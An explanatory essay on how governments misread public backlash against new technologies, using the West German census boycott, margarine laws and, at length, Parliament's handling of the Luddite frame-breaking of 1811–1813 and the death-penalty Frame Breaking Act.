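# When governments misdiagnose public backlash against a new technology

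## What does it mean to misdiagnose a backlash?

People have opposed new technologies for centuries, from coffee and the printing press to nuclear power and artificial intelligence. This opposition amounts to a backlash when it is broad and lasting, and people express it through petitions, votes, boycotts, protest or damage to property. How a government responds depends on why it thinks people object. If it is wrong about the reason, it has misdiagnosed the backlash, and the resulting law may punish the wrong people, restrict the wrong thing or leave the original grievance unresolved.

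One example is West Germany's census of the 1980s, which parliament approved without controversy in March 1982. In January and February 1983 a boycott movement spread across the country. According to the historian Larry Frohman (2012), Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government at first treated the boycott as a matter for the police and failed to see that opposition reached beyond a fringe of anarchists, communists and Greens. A survey for its own Interior Ministry that fall found that 45 percent of the population disagreed that everyone should complete the form, as did 30.7 percent of the people who supported Kohl's conservative parties. Half of those questioned feared misuse of their information. Memories of Nazi rule shaped the protest, but Frohman argues that computers, databases and the networks linking them influenced it more directly.

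The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) halted the count two weeks before it was due to start. In December the judges accepted the questionnaire, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the provisions for transferring the data, including those for comparing it with civil registry records. Those transfers were close to what half the public had feared. The government drafted a new law but, in Frohman's account, kept disparaging the privacy concerns behind the protest. A second boycott met the rescheduled count in 1987. Kohl called the boycott an attack on the democratic system, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Opponents of W. German Census Riot in Berlin, Causing Heavy Damage*, and police raided the Greens' headquarters in Bonn.

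### Terms

A *diagnosis* is a government's explanation of why people are resisting, which it uses to decide how to respond. It may appear in a minister's speech, a committee report or a police file, and one government can hold several at once. A *misdiagnosis* is a diagnosis that contradicts evidence officials had, or could easily have gathered, when they acted.

*Overcriminalization* means creating broader offenses or harsher penalties than the harm requires, or punishing refusal and protest as crimes. One Dutch bill would have required every household to accept a smart meter, which records energy use at short intervals and sends the readings to the network operator. Refusal would have carried six months in prison or a €17,000 fine, according to a presentation by van Elburg. The presentation also says that a voluntary program would reach only 30 percent of homes and hurt the business case.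 Cuijpers and Koops (2012) point out in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* that the European directive behind the bill did not explicitly require the meters to be installed. The Dutch Senate blocked two metering bills in 2009 over privacy.

*Overregulation* means restricting a technology more than its harms warrant, or in ways that do not address opponents' objections. American margarine law is a standard example. At the dairy industry's urging, five states required makers to dye butter substitutes pink. The blog Technology Liberation Front (2016), which favors light regulation, describes these laws in a review of Calestous Juma's history of disputes over new technologies.

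Neither excess proves a misdiagnosis. A government can understand its opponents perfectly well and still threaten them with prison.

Two other failures produce laws that look much like the result of a misdiagnosis. One is a bad remedy for a cause that officials have understood. In 1987 Horst Waffenschmidt of the Interior Ministry said that the government took fears about census data "very seriously" and guaranteed the data's protection, according to the Los Angeles Times in *West Germany Can't Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. He had the cause roughly right, regardless of what his chancellor was saying. The remedy was a redrafted law, a promise, and heavy fines for anyone who still refused. It depended on trust that many people did not have. In a trial census in Stuttgart the year before, about 40 percent had declined to cooperate fully.

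Officials can adjust a poor remedy by trial and error, but if they have the cause wrong, more skill and effort only take them further in the wrong direction. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observes that many apparent blunders are "deft resolution of the wrong problem". He cites nations caught by surprise attack, which had often followed their own plans well but misjudged the situation they were in.

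The other failure is the knowing pretext, where lawmakers give a reason they do not believe. In *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, an interview with The Conversation, Juma describes American laws on the taxation, labeling and sale of margarine as measures meant to block the product. A legislator who voted to have margarine dyed pink to protect butter sales had not misread anybody. To establish a pretext, a historian needs evidence of what lawmakers believed, such as private letters, early drafts or the names of those who asked for the law. Such papers often do not survive, and officials are quick to believe what suits them, so it remains unclear whether some cases were errors or pretexts.

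### A test for misdiagnosis

Four questions sort these failures from one another:

1. What did officials say the cause was?
2. What evidence did they have, or refuse to gather?
3. Did the law follow from that account?
4. What happened next?

The second question matters most, and its answer depends on what evidence was available when. In March 1983, *Census divides (and adds) West Germans* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that more than 300 grassroots groups were urging people not to comply. Hamburg's city government had asked for a two-year postponement, and Franz Josef Strauss, leader of the Bavarian conservatives, had voiced reservations. Anyone in Bonn could have read this, and it fits badly with the view that only a fringe opposed the census. The ministry's survey dates from the fall, months after the court had stopped the count, so it can't be used to fault decisions made in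 the spring. By the second boycott, in 1987, the survey was more than three years old. The charge of misdiagnosis is therefore arguable for the first boycott, when a new government had weeks to react, and much stronger for the second.

The third question helps identify responses that don't match the government's stated diagnosis. Police raids, for example, are a natural response if a government believes extremists are behind a boycott. When a law doesn't follow from the stated cause, the problem is more likely a bad remedy or a pretext than a misdiagnosis. Answers to the fourth question should be recorded, but they don't determine whether the government misdiagnosed the backlash, since it can misread its opponents and still see years of calm, or read them correctly and still face a riot.

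This order of questions guards against hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, people who knew how events had turned out consistently exaggerated what others could have foreseen, and even misremembered their own predictions. Warning people about the bias does little, but arguing that the outcome was not inevitable works better. Fischhoff also recommends consulting original records, such as transcripts of what had reached the Pearl Harbor command before the attack.

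The historian Barbara Tuchman used a similar rule in *The March of Folly*, a study of governments that acted against their own interests. According to Time, in *The March of Folly by Barbara W. Tuchman*, she counted a policy as folly only if people saw it as such at the time and a sensible alternative was available. The New York Review of Books lists a further condition, that a group rather than one individual had acted. Her first condition is a little too easy to meet, because nearly every policy has critics and some of them turn out right by luck. A contemporary objection shows misdiagnosis only if it pointed to something officials could have checked.

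### The usual official explanations

Officials facing a backlash tend to reach for one of a handful of explanations, and each brings a remedy with it.

| Explanation | What officials believe | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People do not understand the technology | Information campaigns, then compulsion if those fail |
| Conspiracy | Agitators, foreign powers or paid organizers stirred it up | Surveillance and prosecution of organizers |
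| Hatred of machines | Objectors reject progress as such | Guards for the machines, punishment for attacks |
| Local selfishness | People want the benefits and want someone else to bear the burden | Overriding local objections, or buying them off |
| Panic | Fear has outrun the danger | Reassurance, or a restriction meant to calm people |

Scholars call the ignorance explanation the *deficit model*, the belief that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it and will accept it once informed. At a workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015), the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele split the model into two assumptions, that better-informed people would support science more and that the task is therefore to give people more knowledge. Research on genetically modified food has tended not to support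 the first assumption. In the introduction to *Resistance to New Technology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) objects more generally that people who start from different assumptions draw different conclusions from the same information. Facts still have some influence, and David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned the workshop against overcorrecting, because nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.

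The same explanation can also lead governments to favor coercion. Brazilian authorities between 1840 and 1860 broadly agreed that popular resistance was holding back smallpox vaccination, and believed that more coercion might solve the problem. But *Smallpox vaccination in the Brazilian province of Paraná, 1853-1863* recounts that vaccine imported from London often spoiled before it reached the people it was meant for. The failed doses gave people reason to doubt the vaccine. One minister at the time had pointed out the spoilage.

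The most common form of the conspiracy explanation is the *outside-agitator explanation*, which holds that conspirators, foreign powers or paid organizers have stirred up opposition that did not start locally. It is sometimes partly true. The dairy lobby did organize against margarine, and Bauer describes the American activist Jeremy Rifkin trying to build a coalition against biotechnology from animal-rights groups, vegetarians and environmentalists. But organizers need people willing to listen. Dan Kahan, a Yale scholar who spoke at the same workshop, argued that people create demand for misinformation by looking for claims that fit what their group already believes, and are not simply a credulous audience for it.

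The original Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the word "Luddite" now implies that they did so because they hated machines. Griffin notes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the name has become shorthand for an unthinking refusal of anything new, although machine-breaking (the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers or crowds, usually in a dispute) was often a way to press employers over wages.

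Panic about a new technology is sometimes described in medical terms. Nineteenth-century writers used "siderodromophobia" for a set of supposed railway illnesses, including a frenzy brought on by the mere sight of a passing locomotive, and Americans later argued about "nuclear phobia". Bauer, in *Technophobia* (1995), objects that such terms present the whole matter as a clinical one, which treats the objector as a patient. The charge of local selfishness also locates the problem in the objector. It can be fair, but some hazards do concentrate near a site, as Bauer notes of cancer risks around nuclear plants, and a neighbor who objects may simply have the most at stake.

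Any of the five may be correct in a given case. All five appeal to officials because they blame the people who object, or whoever prompted them to, rather than the technology or the law.

### Obstacle or signal

Scholars disagree about how far resistance to new technology is justified. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Juma grants that worries over morals, health and the environment are legitimate but argues that unacknowledged economic concerns often lie behind them. In Juma's view, people oppose technologies to avoid losing income, identity, worldview or power, not out of ignorance or because the technologies are new. In *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), written for the World Economic Forum, Juma adds that resistance grows when the benefits seem likely to go to a few while the risks spread widely, and that established industries often hold back clean energy.

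The best argument for this view is that people can easily give reasons other than their real ones. A legislator who believed the campaign against margarine would have looked for a danger in the product, while families who needed a cheaper fat kept paying for butter. The people who lose most from such a delay may never join the debate. Juma warns that scientific evidence may harden resistance if it does not address the underlying loss. His remedy is to share benefits and risks more fairly, rather than to push resistance aside. The Technology Liberation Front's reviewer found that proposal vague and worried that it could give vested interests a veto.

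However, "loss" is broad enough to cover almost any objection, including that of West Germans who feared losing control of their personal information. Juma also says that perceptions drive resistance, "not actual evidence", which hardly accounts for opponents who have judged their losses accurately.

Bauer focuses on the effects of resistance rather than its causes, and compares it to acute pain. Pain alerts a person that something is going wrong and makes them reconsider and change what they are doing. He argues that resistance does the same for a technological project. His strongest evidence is nuclear power, where protest pushed safety standards above anything the industry had envisaged. Protest also served as a check on inflated forecasts. Output in 1990 was about half of what had been projected in 1977, and the forecast for 2000 had fallen to less than a quarter of its earlier level.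 If governments had silenced the protesters, they would have lost that correction. Bauer adds that repression may suppress resistance for a time but often strengthens it and widens its support.

Public scrutiny helped raise the unit cost of nuclear electricity to 571 percent of its 1968 level by 1980, and a supporter of the industry could call that damage. Bauer accepts that other factors also affected the industry's fortunes. The analogy between resistance and pain is limited too, because pain can mislead about where the fault lies. Dairy farmers had good reason to fear that margarine would hurt their sales, but nothing was wrong with the margarine. *Towards a functional analysis of resistance* (1995) allows for such cases by treating resistance as primarily useful and only secondarily harmful, though Bauer offers that ranking as speculation.

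Margarine fits Juma's account, while the census fits Bauer's better, because the court found a fault in the law close to the one the public had complained about. Officials cannot know beforehand which kind of case they face, so they need to find out who stands to lose and whether the objectors have noticed a real defect. They need to ask the objectors rather than guess, because politicians often misjudge even their own voters.

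### Which cases history keeps

The historical record overrepresents failures. Fischhoff remarks that historians and journalists notice disorder and find a reign without wars or earthquakes uneventful. People looking for patterns also focus on the cases where two things occurred together and neglect the rest. Here the neglected cases are governments that misread a backlash and suffered nothing for it, governments that read one correctly and had no crisis, and governments that understood their opponents and failed anyway. Without these cases, nobody can say how often officials misdiagnose opposition or how much a misdiagnosis raises the chance of a bad result, though the famous cases can still show how the error happens.

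Milder opposition also leaves fewer records. Griffin points out that archives rarely preserve threats against machines, let alone grumbling about them, so the recorded attacks are probably a small part of the opposition. Scholars then choose among the cases that survive. Juma's chapters range from coffee and the printing of the Koran through margarine, electricity and recorded sound to genetically modified salmon, and he chose each subject because people had fought over it.

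Most of the familiar cases are also British or European. Juma ranges more widely than most, but Bauer says his volume leaves out the Far East, the Third World and Eastern Europe, where resistance "may have a different angle altogether". Rio de Janeiro's vaccine revolt, five days of violence in November 1904, may be an example. Brown University Library's *The Vaccine Riots and the Difficulty of Modernization in Rio de Janeiro* describes how the government's campaign to rebuild the city along European lines drove more than 20,000 poor and largely Afro-Brazilian residents from their homes between 1902 and 1906. Many of those who took part in the revolt were angry about their housing as well as the vaccine.

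## What did Parliament think the Luddites wanted?

The Luddite riots of 1811 and 1812 are the best-known British case. They began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked machines called frames, and spread to wool and cotton workers farther north. Parliament debated the riots at length, so ministers' explanations survive, along with many of the letters they received from Nottingham. The letters show how much the government knew when it made frame-breaking punishable by death.

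### The stocking trade

Merchants called hosiers ran the trade. They gave out work to knitters, most of whom lived in the villages around Nottingham, and paid them by the piece. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) reports that few knitters owned the frame they worked on. Most rented one and owed the rent each week even if they had produced nothing.

By 1811 demand for stockings and lace had fallen and piece rates were falling with it. During an earlier boom, people from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which had drawn in more workers than the trade could now support. Knitters accused these owners of being among the first to cut wages. Some hosiers paid in goods instead of cash. The old customs limiting entry to the trade were also breaking down as hosiers took on more women and apprentices, which made it harder for knitters to defend their rates.

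The wide frame caused the most anger. Knitters had long used it without dispute to make pantaloons and other goods. A traditional stocking came off the frame as a tube, but a worker with little training could use a wide frame to make a flat sheet of cloth, which was then cut into stocking shapes and sewn up the back. Knitters despised these "cut-ups" as cheap, inferior goods that would ruin the trade's reputation. They also thought cut-ups were illegal, because they believed the Framework Knitters' Company's charter from Charles II permitted only stockings made in the traditional way and allowed the destruction of frames that made anything else. In December 1811 the Nottingham Review explained that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and deceptive.

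The Duke of Newcastle, the Crown's representative in the county, saw it differently. He told the home secretary, Richard Ryder, in November that a new machine had let manufacturers hire women in place of men, and that the rioters wanted higher wages than their employers could or would pay. He missed the complaint about quality but noticed that pay and hiring were in dispute.

### Petitions, bargains and hammers

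Textile workers had already sought help through the law. A history republished by the French group Pièces et main d'œuvre describes the appeals that weavers and cloth finishers made to Parliament between 1800 and 1812 as costly and fruitless. Cotton workers petitioned for relief, and The Victorian Web quotes the committee that turned them down. The committee lamented the "great distress" but held that Parliament could not interfere with the freedom of trade without making matters worse. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand, had relied on old statutes to fight the gig mill, a finishing machine. Parliament took evidence on their trade in 1803 and 1806, then repealed the statutes in 1809. More mill owners began installing shearing frames, which threatened to wipe out the croppers' work.

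The Nottinghamshire knitters put pressure on their employers directly, and at first they did little damage. Early in 1811 men broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and took the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups. The frames could not run without these wires but worked again once they were put back, so the knitters were in effect using them as leverage. The hosiers who made cut-ups refused to compromise. On March 11 a crowd marched into Nottingham to put its case to the employers and left quietly when magistrates called out troops. Later that day another crowd broke 50 frames at Arnold. The town's hosiers met two weeks later, condemned the attacks, and recommended that the trade pay "the old prices" for properly made stockings.

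That agreement seems to have held through the summer, but it broke down in the autumn as trade worsened and more hosiers used wide frames. On November 10 attackers tried to enter a hosier's house at Bulwell, and gunfire from inside killed one of them. The rest forced their way in and smashed all the wide frames and, in revenge, the furniture, but left the standard frames alone. Later that month knitters also broke frames whose owners paid reduced prices, and some frames operated by women. So they chose targets by how an employer behaved as well as by type of machine, and part of their aim was to keep cheaper workers out.

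Violence fell again when hosiers offered better terms in November and December, and resumed once it became clear that many would ignore any agreement. The Home Office could have seen this pattern in the letters it received. Newcastle wrote to Ryder on December 29 that he hoped such agreements would end the disorder. On February 11 Thomas Becher wrote blaming hosiers who had not paid the rates agreed in the spring, and suggested that Parliament fix a table of frame rents. A day later Thomas Hayne, an established hosier, conceded to Ryder that some of his fellow hosiers were provoking workers by paying in goods and cutting wages, though he blamed outsiders who rented out frames as an investment more.

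### The frame-breaking bill

On February 14 Ryder asked the House of Commons for a law making frame-breaking a capital crime. An act of 1788 already punished it with up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Ryder assured members that the riots had no cause beyond "the disputes of the masters and journeymen". He traced the trouble to a boom four years earlier, when South America had opened to British trade and people with no direct interest in the industry had set up frames to rent. About two years later the market began to fail, and manufacturers discharged workers. Hayne's letter had made a similar point about outside investors. Ryder declined to discuss the disputes themselves, as "it could answer no good purpose".

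Ryder said rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames. The government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between November 14 and December 9, a larger force than any earlier local disturbance had required. Two more regiments had followed in January. He admitted that the disturbances had been diminishing and for more than a week had "altogether subsided", but he feared they would return.

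Ryder's diagnosis was incomplete, but most of what he said about the slump was right. He left out cut-ups, payment in goods and the broken price agreements, and his bill addressed none of the causes he did name. John Smith, who represented Nottingham, did tell the House that some masters paid in linen, shoes or food at inflated prices, so that a man who had earned 20 shillings a week probably got five shillings less in value. He said that others cheated when they measured the work, and that he had never seen as much misery as on his last visit to the town. According to Hansard, he later clarified that only the lesser masters paid in goods.

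Spencer Perceval, the prime minister, saw no point in an inquiry. He said payment in goods might be improper, but masters and workmen were the best judges of their own bargains. If the riots came from a decline in trade, no committee could reopen European markets that the war had closed. Whatever the cause, he said, the government had to put the riots down. The House gave Ryder leave to bring in his bill by 49 votes to 11 and rejected a committee of inquiry by 40 to 15.

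Perceval's argument about the war had some merit, but it did not apply to frame rents, payment in goods, or prices that hosiers had agreed to and then refused to pay. Parliament had the power to regulate all three. Perceval left them alone because he thought regulation would do harm, which made the cause of the riots seem irrelevant. At this stage the government's failure was more a bad remedy than a misdiagnosis.

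Critics of the bill concentrated on whether it would work. In the second debate, on February 17, Hansard records James Abercromby pointing out that the authorities had not obtained a single conviction under the existing law. No frame-breaker had been transported, so nobody could say that transportation had failed as a deterrent. The rioters were already remarkably loyal to one another, and the threat of hanging would give them another reason to keep silent. Charles Wynn argued that an inquiry could have established why witnesses held back, and that Parliament could then have punished anyone who intimidated them.

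Samuel Romilly, the leading campaigner against capital punishment, thought the bill aimed at the wrong people. He saw the danger as an organized conspiracy, but the bill covered individual acts, so an apprentice who broke a tool in a quarrel with his master could hang for it. Romilly also asked which member could say whether the workmen rioted to retaliate against masters who had treated them badly or to destroy machines that reduced the need for labor. He said the House knew "little or nothing" about the subject.

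The warning about witnesses had evidence behind it. According to Hansard, John Curwen told the Commons on February 18 that stealing lead was a capital offense in Cumberland, but that nobody had ever been convicted of it there because the penalty shocked witnesses and they would not come forward. Randall quotes a letter in which Nottingham's town clerk reported that his own informers would stop helping him if their information could get a man hanged. Hansard also records that another member, Sir Arthur Piggott, feared the bill would give frame-breakers a reason to murder witnesses. Informers were already being intimidated, and the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatened them with death.

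William Herbert offered an alternative. Ryder had complained that people who rented frames often secretly allowed them to be destroyed. Herbert proposed making the tenant liable for the value of the frame, so that he had a reason to protect it, and making the county pay for damage, so that other residents would want to prevent it. This at least addressed the problem ministers had described, but it would have been hard on a knitter who could barely pay the rent and had armed men at the door. Lord Holland later suggested a fairer version in the House of Lords, in which a tenant who had made every reasonable effort to protect the frame would owe nothing.

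The government's best argument was deterrence in an emergency. Small, disguised parties were attacking isolated cottages at night, and neither soldiers nor rewards nor police sent from London had produced a conviction. If the authorities could not catch more of the attackers, they could still try to deter them with a more frightening punishment. Charles Bathurst told the Commons that the threat would reach many people even though few would be punished, and that "the forfeiture of a few lives" was a small sacrifice for peace. Ryder stressed that the measure was temporary. When Romilly proposed limiting it to groups of three or more, Perceval replied that the rioters would simply send one man to each cottage.

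That reply was fair, given how carefully the rioters had worked. But a heavier penalty deters less if it also makes conviction less likely, and ministers had no evidence about which effect would be larger. Ryder conceded that the bill would not make detection easier. It passed its second reading by 94 votes to 17, and at its final Commons reading he recommended it "not in the certainty, but in the hope" of stopping the disturbances. William Lamb, a supporter of the bill who later became prime minister as Lord Melbourne, argued against an inquiry into the disputes between masters and men. He said it would inflame the workmen, because they generally concluded that their masters had infringed their rights.

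### Byron and the Lords

The poet Lord Byron, whose family home was in Nottinghamshire, gave his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill on February 27. Two days earlier, in a letter quoted by King's Collections' *Britannia*, he had told Lord Holland he was afraid of seeming "half a frame-breaker myself". In the speech, which Hansard prints in full, Byron said he had recently been in the county and that only "absolute want" could have driven once honest and industrious people to such acts. He mocked the troops for marching from village to village and arriving after the frames had been broken. He thought early meetings to weigh the grievances of masters and men might have restored order, and he asked the Lords to investigate before they passed a "death-bill". He said the court would need "twelve butchers for a jury" to convict a starving man under such a law.

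Byron's own diagnosis was uneven. He mentioned that the new frames produced inferior work, but he said more about how they let one man do the work of many, and he said nothing about rents or payment in goods. He thought the deeper cause was 18 years of war. Other opponents of the bill also blamed the war, or the Orders in Council, the government's decrees for blockading ports under French control. They had already been attacking those policies, so this explanation was convenient for them. Their request for an inquiry was better justified, because an inquiry could have tested their account as well as the government's.

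In the same debate Lord Eldon, the lord chancellor, gave a different cause from Ryder's. He said the riots came from a "mistaken notion" among the workers that improvements in machinery hurt them, when in fact they benefited. Nearly two centuries later, scholars named this kind of explanation the deficit model. Lord Lauderdale opposed the bill but agreed with Eldon on this point, so the mistake was not confined to ministers. Lord Grenville objected that the existing law was 20 years old and nobody had ever enforced it. His side tried to adjourn the debate and lost by 32 votes to 17.

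By March 2 Lord Liverpool, a senior minister, had moved further from Ryder's account. He acknowledged the workers' distress but, according to Hansard, said the reason for the bill was "a conspiracy against the machinery" of a kind that had always appeared when machines replaced manual labor. His description would have been fairly accurate for the croppers near Huddersfield, who had begun smashing shearing frames on February 22. But the bill protected stocking and lace frames, and knitters in Nottinghamshire were attacking a machine they had accepted for years when it made other goods.

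The Lords dropped the bare word "damage" from the bill after Grenville warned that the slightest injury to a frame could put a man's life at risk, but they refused to limit the crime to conspiracies. According to Hansard, Lord Carlisle complained at the final reading that ministers had given the House no information to justify the penalty. He wanted to try a separate bill for local watch patrols first.

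Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* took effect on March 20. It prescribed death for destroying a frame or the goods on it, and for forcing entry to a building with intent to do so, even if the intruder broke nothing. Anyone whose house held a rented frame that was destroyed had to tell the owner within 24 hours, if the owner or a known agent lived within 12 miles, and go before a magistrate within 48 hours. Those who didn't faced a fine and imprisonment. The Act was to expire on March 1, 1814.

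The forced-entry clause can reasonably be called overcriminalization, because it allowed a man to be hanged before he had damaged any property. The duty to report made more sense, because it addressed the shortage of evidence, but it put tenants in a difficult position, since the Luddites were threatening to kill anyone who informed.

### From trade dispute to conspiracy

Over the next few months officials had new reasons to be afraid. Machine-breaking spread through parts of Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire. In April about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Huddersfield, and rioters burned a mill at Westhoughton in Lancashire. That month gunmen also killed the manufacturer William Horsfall on a public road in daylight. In May John Bellingham, a man with no connection to the Luddites, shot Perceval dead. Liverpool became prime minister, and Lord Sidmouth replaced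 Ryder at the Home Office.

The new government gave sealed papers on the disturbances to a secret committee in each House. In its report of July 8, printed by Hansard, the Commons committee said that rioters had started by destroying machinery but had soon turned to seizing weapons. It said the rioters had secret committees of their own, delegates who carried messages between towns, and an oath that bound members to kill traitors. It attributed the attacks to "organized systems of unlawful violence". But its members admitted that they could not say what the organization's ultimate aim was, or whether it had any purpose beyond trade. They had seen no evidence that anyone was funding the rioters or that people of higher rank backed them.

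The Lords committee went further, reporting that people who knew the state of the country well believed some of those involved were aiming at "revolutionary measures of the most dangerous description," as quoted by the Victorian Web. The committee said it thought it best not to detail the information behind this opinion.

Some of the evidence came from informers. In a deposition in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, a Barnsley man swore that two others had given him the oath in a country lane and explained his duties as a member of a secret committee. These were to attend meetings, collect subscriptions for the delegates' expenses, and correspond with other committees. This is evidence of organization, but workers in an ordinary dispute could have used the same arrangements to coordinate and raise money.

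Samuel Whitbread, an opposition member of the Commons committee, had tried to test the papers by calling witnesses. According to Hansard, he told the House on July 10 that he had lost two votes on this, one with seven of 17 members in favor and the other with nine of 19. Lord Castlereagh, introducing the government's bill earlier in the debate, had argued that spoken evidence would not have given the committee a better view of the case. The "present aspect" of the evil mattered more to him than its source. He accepted that distress and high food prices had started the trouble, but argued that the rioters had discovered their own power while fighting their masters and had then "sought new enemies". William Wilberforce, the antislavery campaigner and member for Yorkshire, called the disease political and blamed publications that turned people against the government.

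Whitbread also objected to the authorities' use of spies. Of about 40 people who gathered on Dean Moor in April, shortly before the burning of the Westhoughton mill, ten were militiamen in disguise. One of them had tried to persuade another person to burn down a workhouse with the poor still inside. In a later speech reported by Hansard, Whitbread said he had fallen under suspicion himself. Unemployed people in Bolton had written to ask him whether they should petition Parliament, and he had advised them to set out their grievances. Some people took his reply as a sign that he led the rioters.

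The bill that followed was temporary and applied at first only to the disturbed counties. It let magistrates search for hidden weapons, call in privately owned arms, and disperse crowds at once. Its opening paragraph, in Luddite Bicentenary's *The draft Preservation of Public Peace Bill is published* (2012), referred to "evil disposed Persons" collecting arms and to illegal associations linked by delegates. The official explanation no longer mentioned wages, prices or machinery. Gangs were stealing guns, so the power to search for weapons addressed a real threat, whatever the thieves intended. But ministers did not offer enough proof for the claim that bodies of men were training as an army.

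Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's representative in the West Riding of Yorkshire, looked for that proof. Castlereagh had cited alarming reports from Fitzwilliam's office when he introduced the bill. On July 25, after a day of talking to different people in the area, Fitzwilliam wrote to Sidmouth that the country was not in the alarming state people supposed (letter reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive). He had asked for evidence of the reported drilling at night and found none, and he called the reports "the offspring of fear, quite imaginary, and mere invention". But a gang had recently taken every gun in the village of Clifton, and he was sure that a combination existed which was "very formidable to property and persons". He thought its members had probably come together to destroy machinery and had then turned on the owners to frighten them into giving it up.

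The letter came too late to count against the committees' reports, but it shows how easily the committees could have checked the story about drilling. They could call witnesses, and Whitbread had asked them to. The charge of misdiagnosis is stronger by July than in February, but it applies only to the claims of revolution, because Fitzwilliam confirmed that the violence was organized. In 1817 an opposition speaker went much further and said that nine-tenths of the 1812 committee's allegations had proved false when examined under oath, according to Hansard's *Habeas Corpus Suspension Bill*. He was arguing against another set of emergency powers, so the figure is best treated as rhetoric.

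Historians still disagree about how close Luddism came to insurrection. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson took the evidence of plotting seriously and saw a movement often on the edge of revolutionary aims. In *The Luddites* (1970), Malcolm Thomis treated machine-breaking as mainly an industrial matter and distrusted what informers had said about politics. Randall emphasizes how much the regions differed. Delegates from the East Midlands did visit workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire, and other people who wanted violent political change were also writing to one another in secret. It is uncertain whether these networks joined up, or whether the delegates were asking other trades for support, as workers in a dispute usually did. In the West Riding, crime and customary activity in the fields, woods and lanes around the mill towns also heightened people's fear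 of Luddism, which makes it harder to tell how much of the movement was real and how much was rumor.

### The knitters' own bill

Another committee was hearing from the knitters while the secret committees read their papers. After the frame-breaking subsided in Nottinghamshire, the knitters had formed a United Committee under Gravenor Henson to ask Parliament to regulate the trade, and had gathered signatures from around the county. Their bill was meant to prevent fraud in making stockings and lace and in paying workers. Nobody can be sure how many of its supporters had also broken frames, but its aims match many of the demands in the Luddites' letters and posters.

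Henson was optimistic. "We have only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", he wrote, meaning followers of the economist Adam Smith. But continuing violence hurt the knitters' case. In April two men had shot and wounded a hosier named William Trentham, who was said to have cut the wages of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. In June the town clerk warned Ryder that Luddites had learned that fear of assassination worked well on employers.

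When the committee called the hosiers in July, one of them, John Parker, admitted that the rules would not affect his business, but he opposed them because he objected to any constraint on trade, as Luddite Bicentenary recounts. He even complained about the trouble of drawing up a list of prices. Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012) reports that the committee confirmed that workers suffered various deductions from their pay. The committee doubted that legislation alone could stop the abuses, and believed that trade should be left as far as possible "to find its own level". It recommended removing some of the clauses on stockings, keeping rules for lace, and passing the bill as an experiment until early 1815.

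Parliament eventually investigated the knitters' grievances. Its committee found that some of them were real and proposed a temporary law to test whether regulation would help. Ministers had also asked for a trial period when they sought the death penalty.

The Lords rejected the framework-knitters' bill in a single afternoon on July 24 by postponing it for three months. In Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012), Lauderdale objects that a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss their workers whenever trade was slack, and that banning a cheap product would deprive people of something they wanted. These were serious economic objections, and Lauderdale had opposed hanging frame-breakers. Holland, who had also opposed it, called the knitters' bill mischievous. Liverpool said that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery, although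 the two provisions Lauderdale had described concerned pay and the quality of goods. Sidmouth hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

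## Did punishing machine-breakers work?

Opponents of the 1812 Act had predicted that witnesses would stay silent if their evidence could get a man hanged. On November 29, 1813, when ministers asked the House of Commons to renew the Act for another year, John Smith of Nottingham said that it had not produced a single conviction. He said he knew from local observation that the death penalty made people unwilling to prosecute. According to Hansard, ministers did not dispute the lack of convictions, and Parliament repealed the Act three weeks later. No court seems to have convicted anyone under the Act in the 21 months it was in force.

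The 1788 law did better than the 1812 Act, although Parliament had called the existing penalties "ineffectual" in the new Act's preamble. The Nottinghamshire assizes of March 1812 still had to use the older law because the offenses predated the new Act. Randall reports that the court heard seven cases of frame-breaking and five of riotous assembly. It transported two men for 14 years and three for seven, and acquitted the rest.

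This fits Smith's explanation, though five convictions are not many to go on. Charles Bathurst, replying for the government, complained that Smith had offered no facts. He argued that the penalty had deterred far more frame-breakers than prosecutors, because the attacks stopped as soon as the Act passed. On that view, the lack of convictions was a sign of success. But *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes another wave of frame-breaking in the winter of 1812–13, when the death penalty was still in force. None of those frame-breakers was convicted under the Act, so a lack of offenders does not fully explain the lack of convictions.

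Francis Horner gave the Commons a third explanation, that the courts had dealt with the Luddites under older laws. The trials at York are an example.

### The York trials

The 1812 Act did not cover the croppers' shearing frames, so it could not have helped prosecutors in Yorkshire. In January 1813 the government convened a court at York, called a special commission, to deal with the disturbances. The catalog entry for Leeds University Library's *Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813* refers to the trials of 64 Luddites on various charges. The authorities hanged 17 men, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, and none of them had been convicted of breaking a machine.

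| Men hanged | Offense |
|---|---|
| 3 | Murdering the manufacturer William Horsfall |
| 5 | Beginning to demolish William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds |
| 3 | Burglary at Samuel Moxon's house, where they took money, butter and clothes |
| 3 | Stealing firearms from George Haigh's house |
| 3 | Robbery at James Brook's house |

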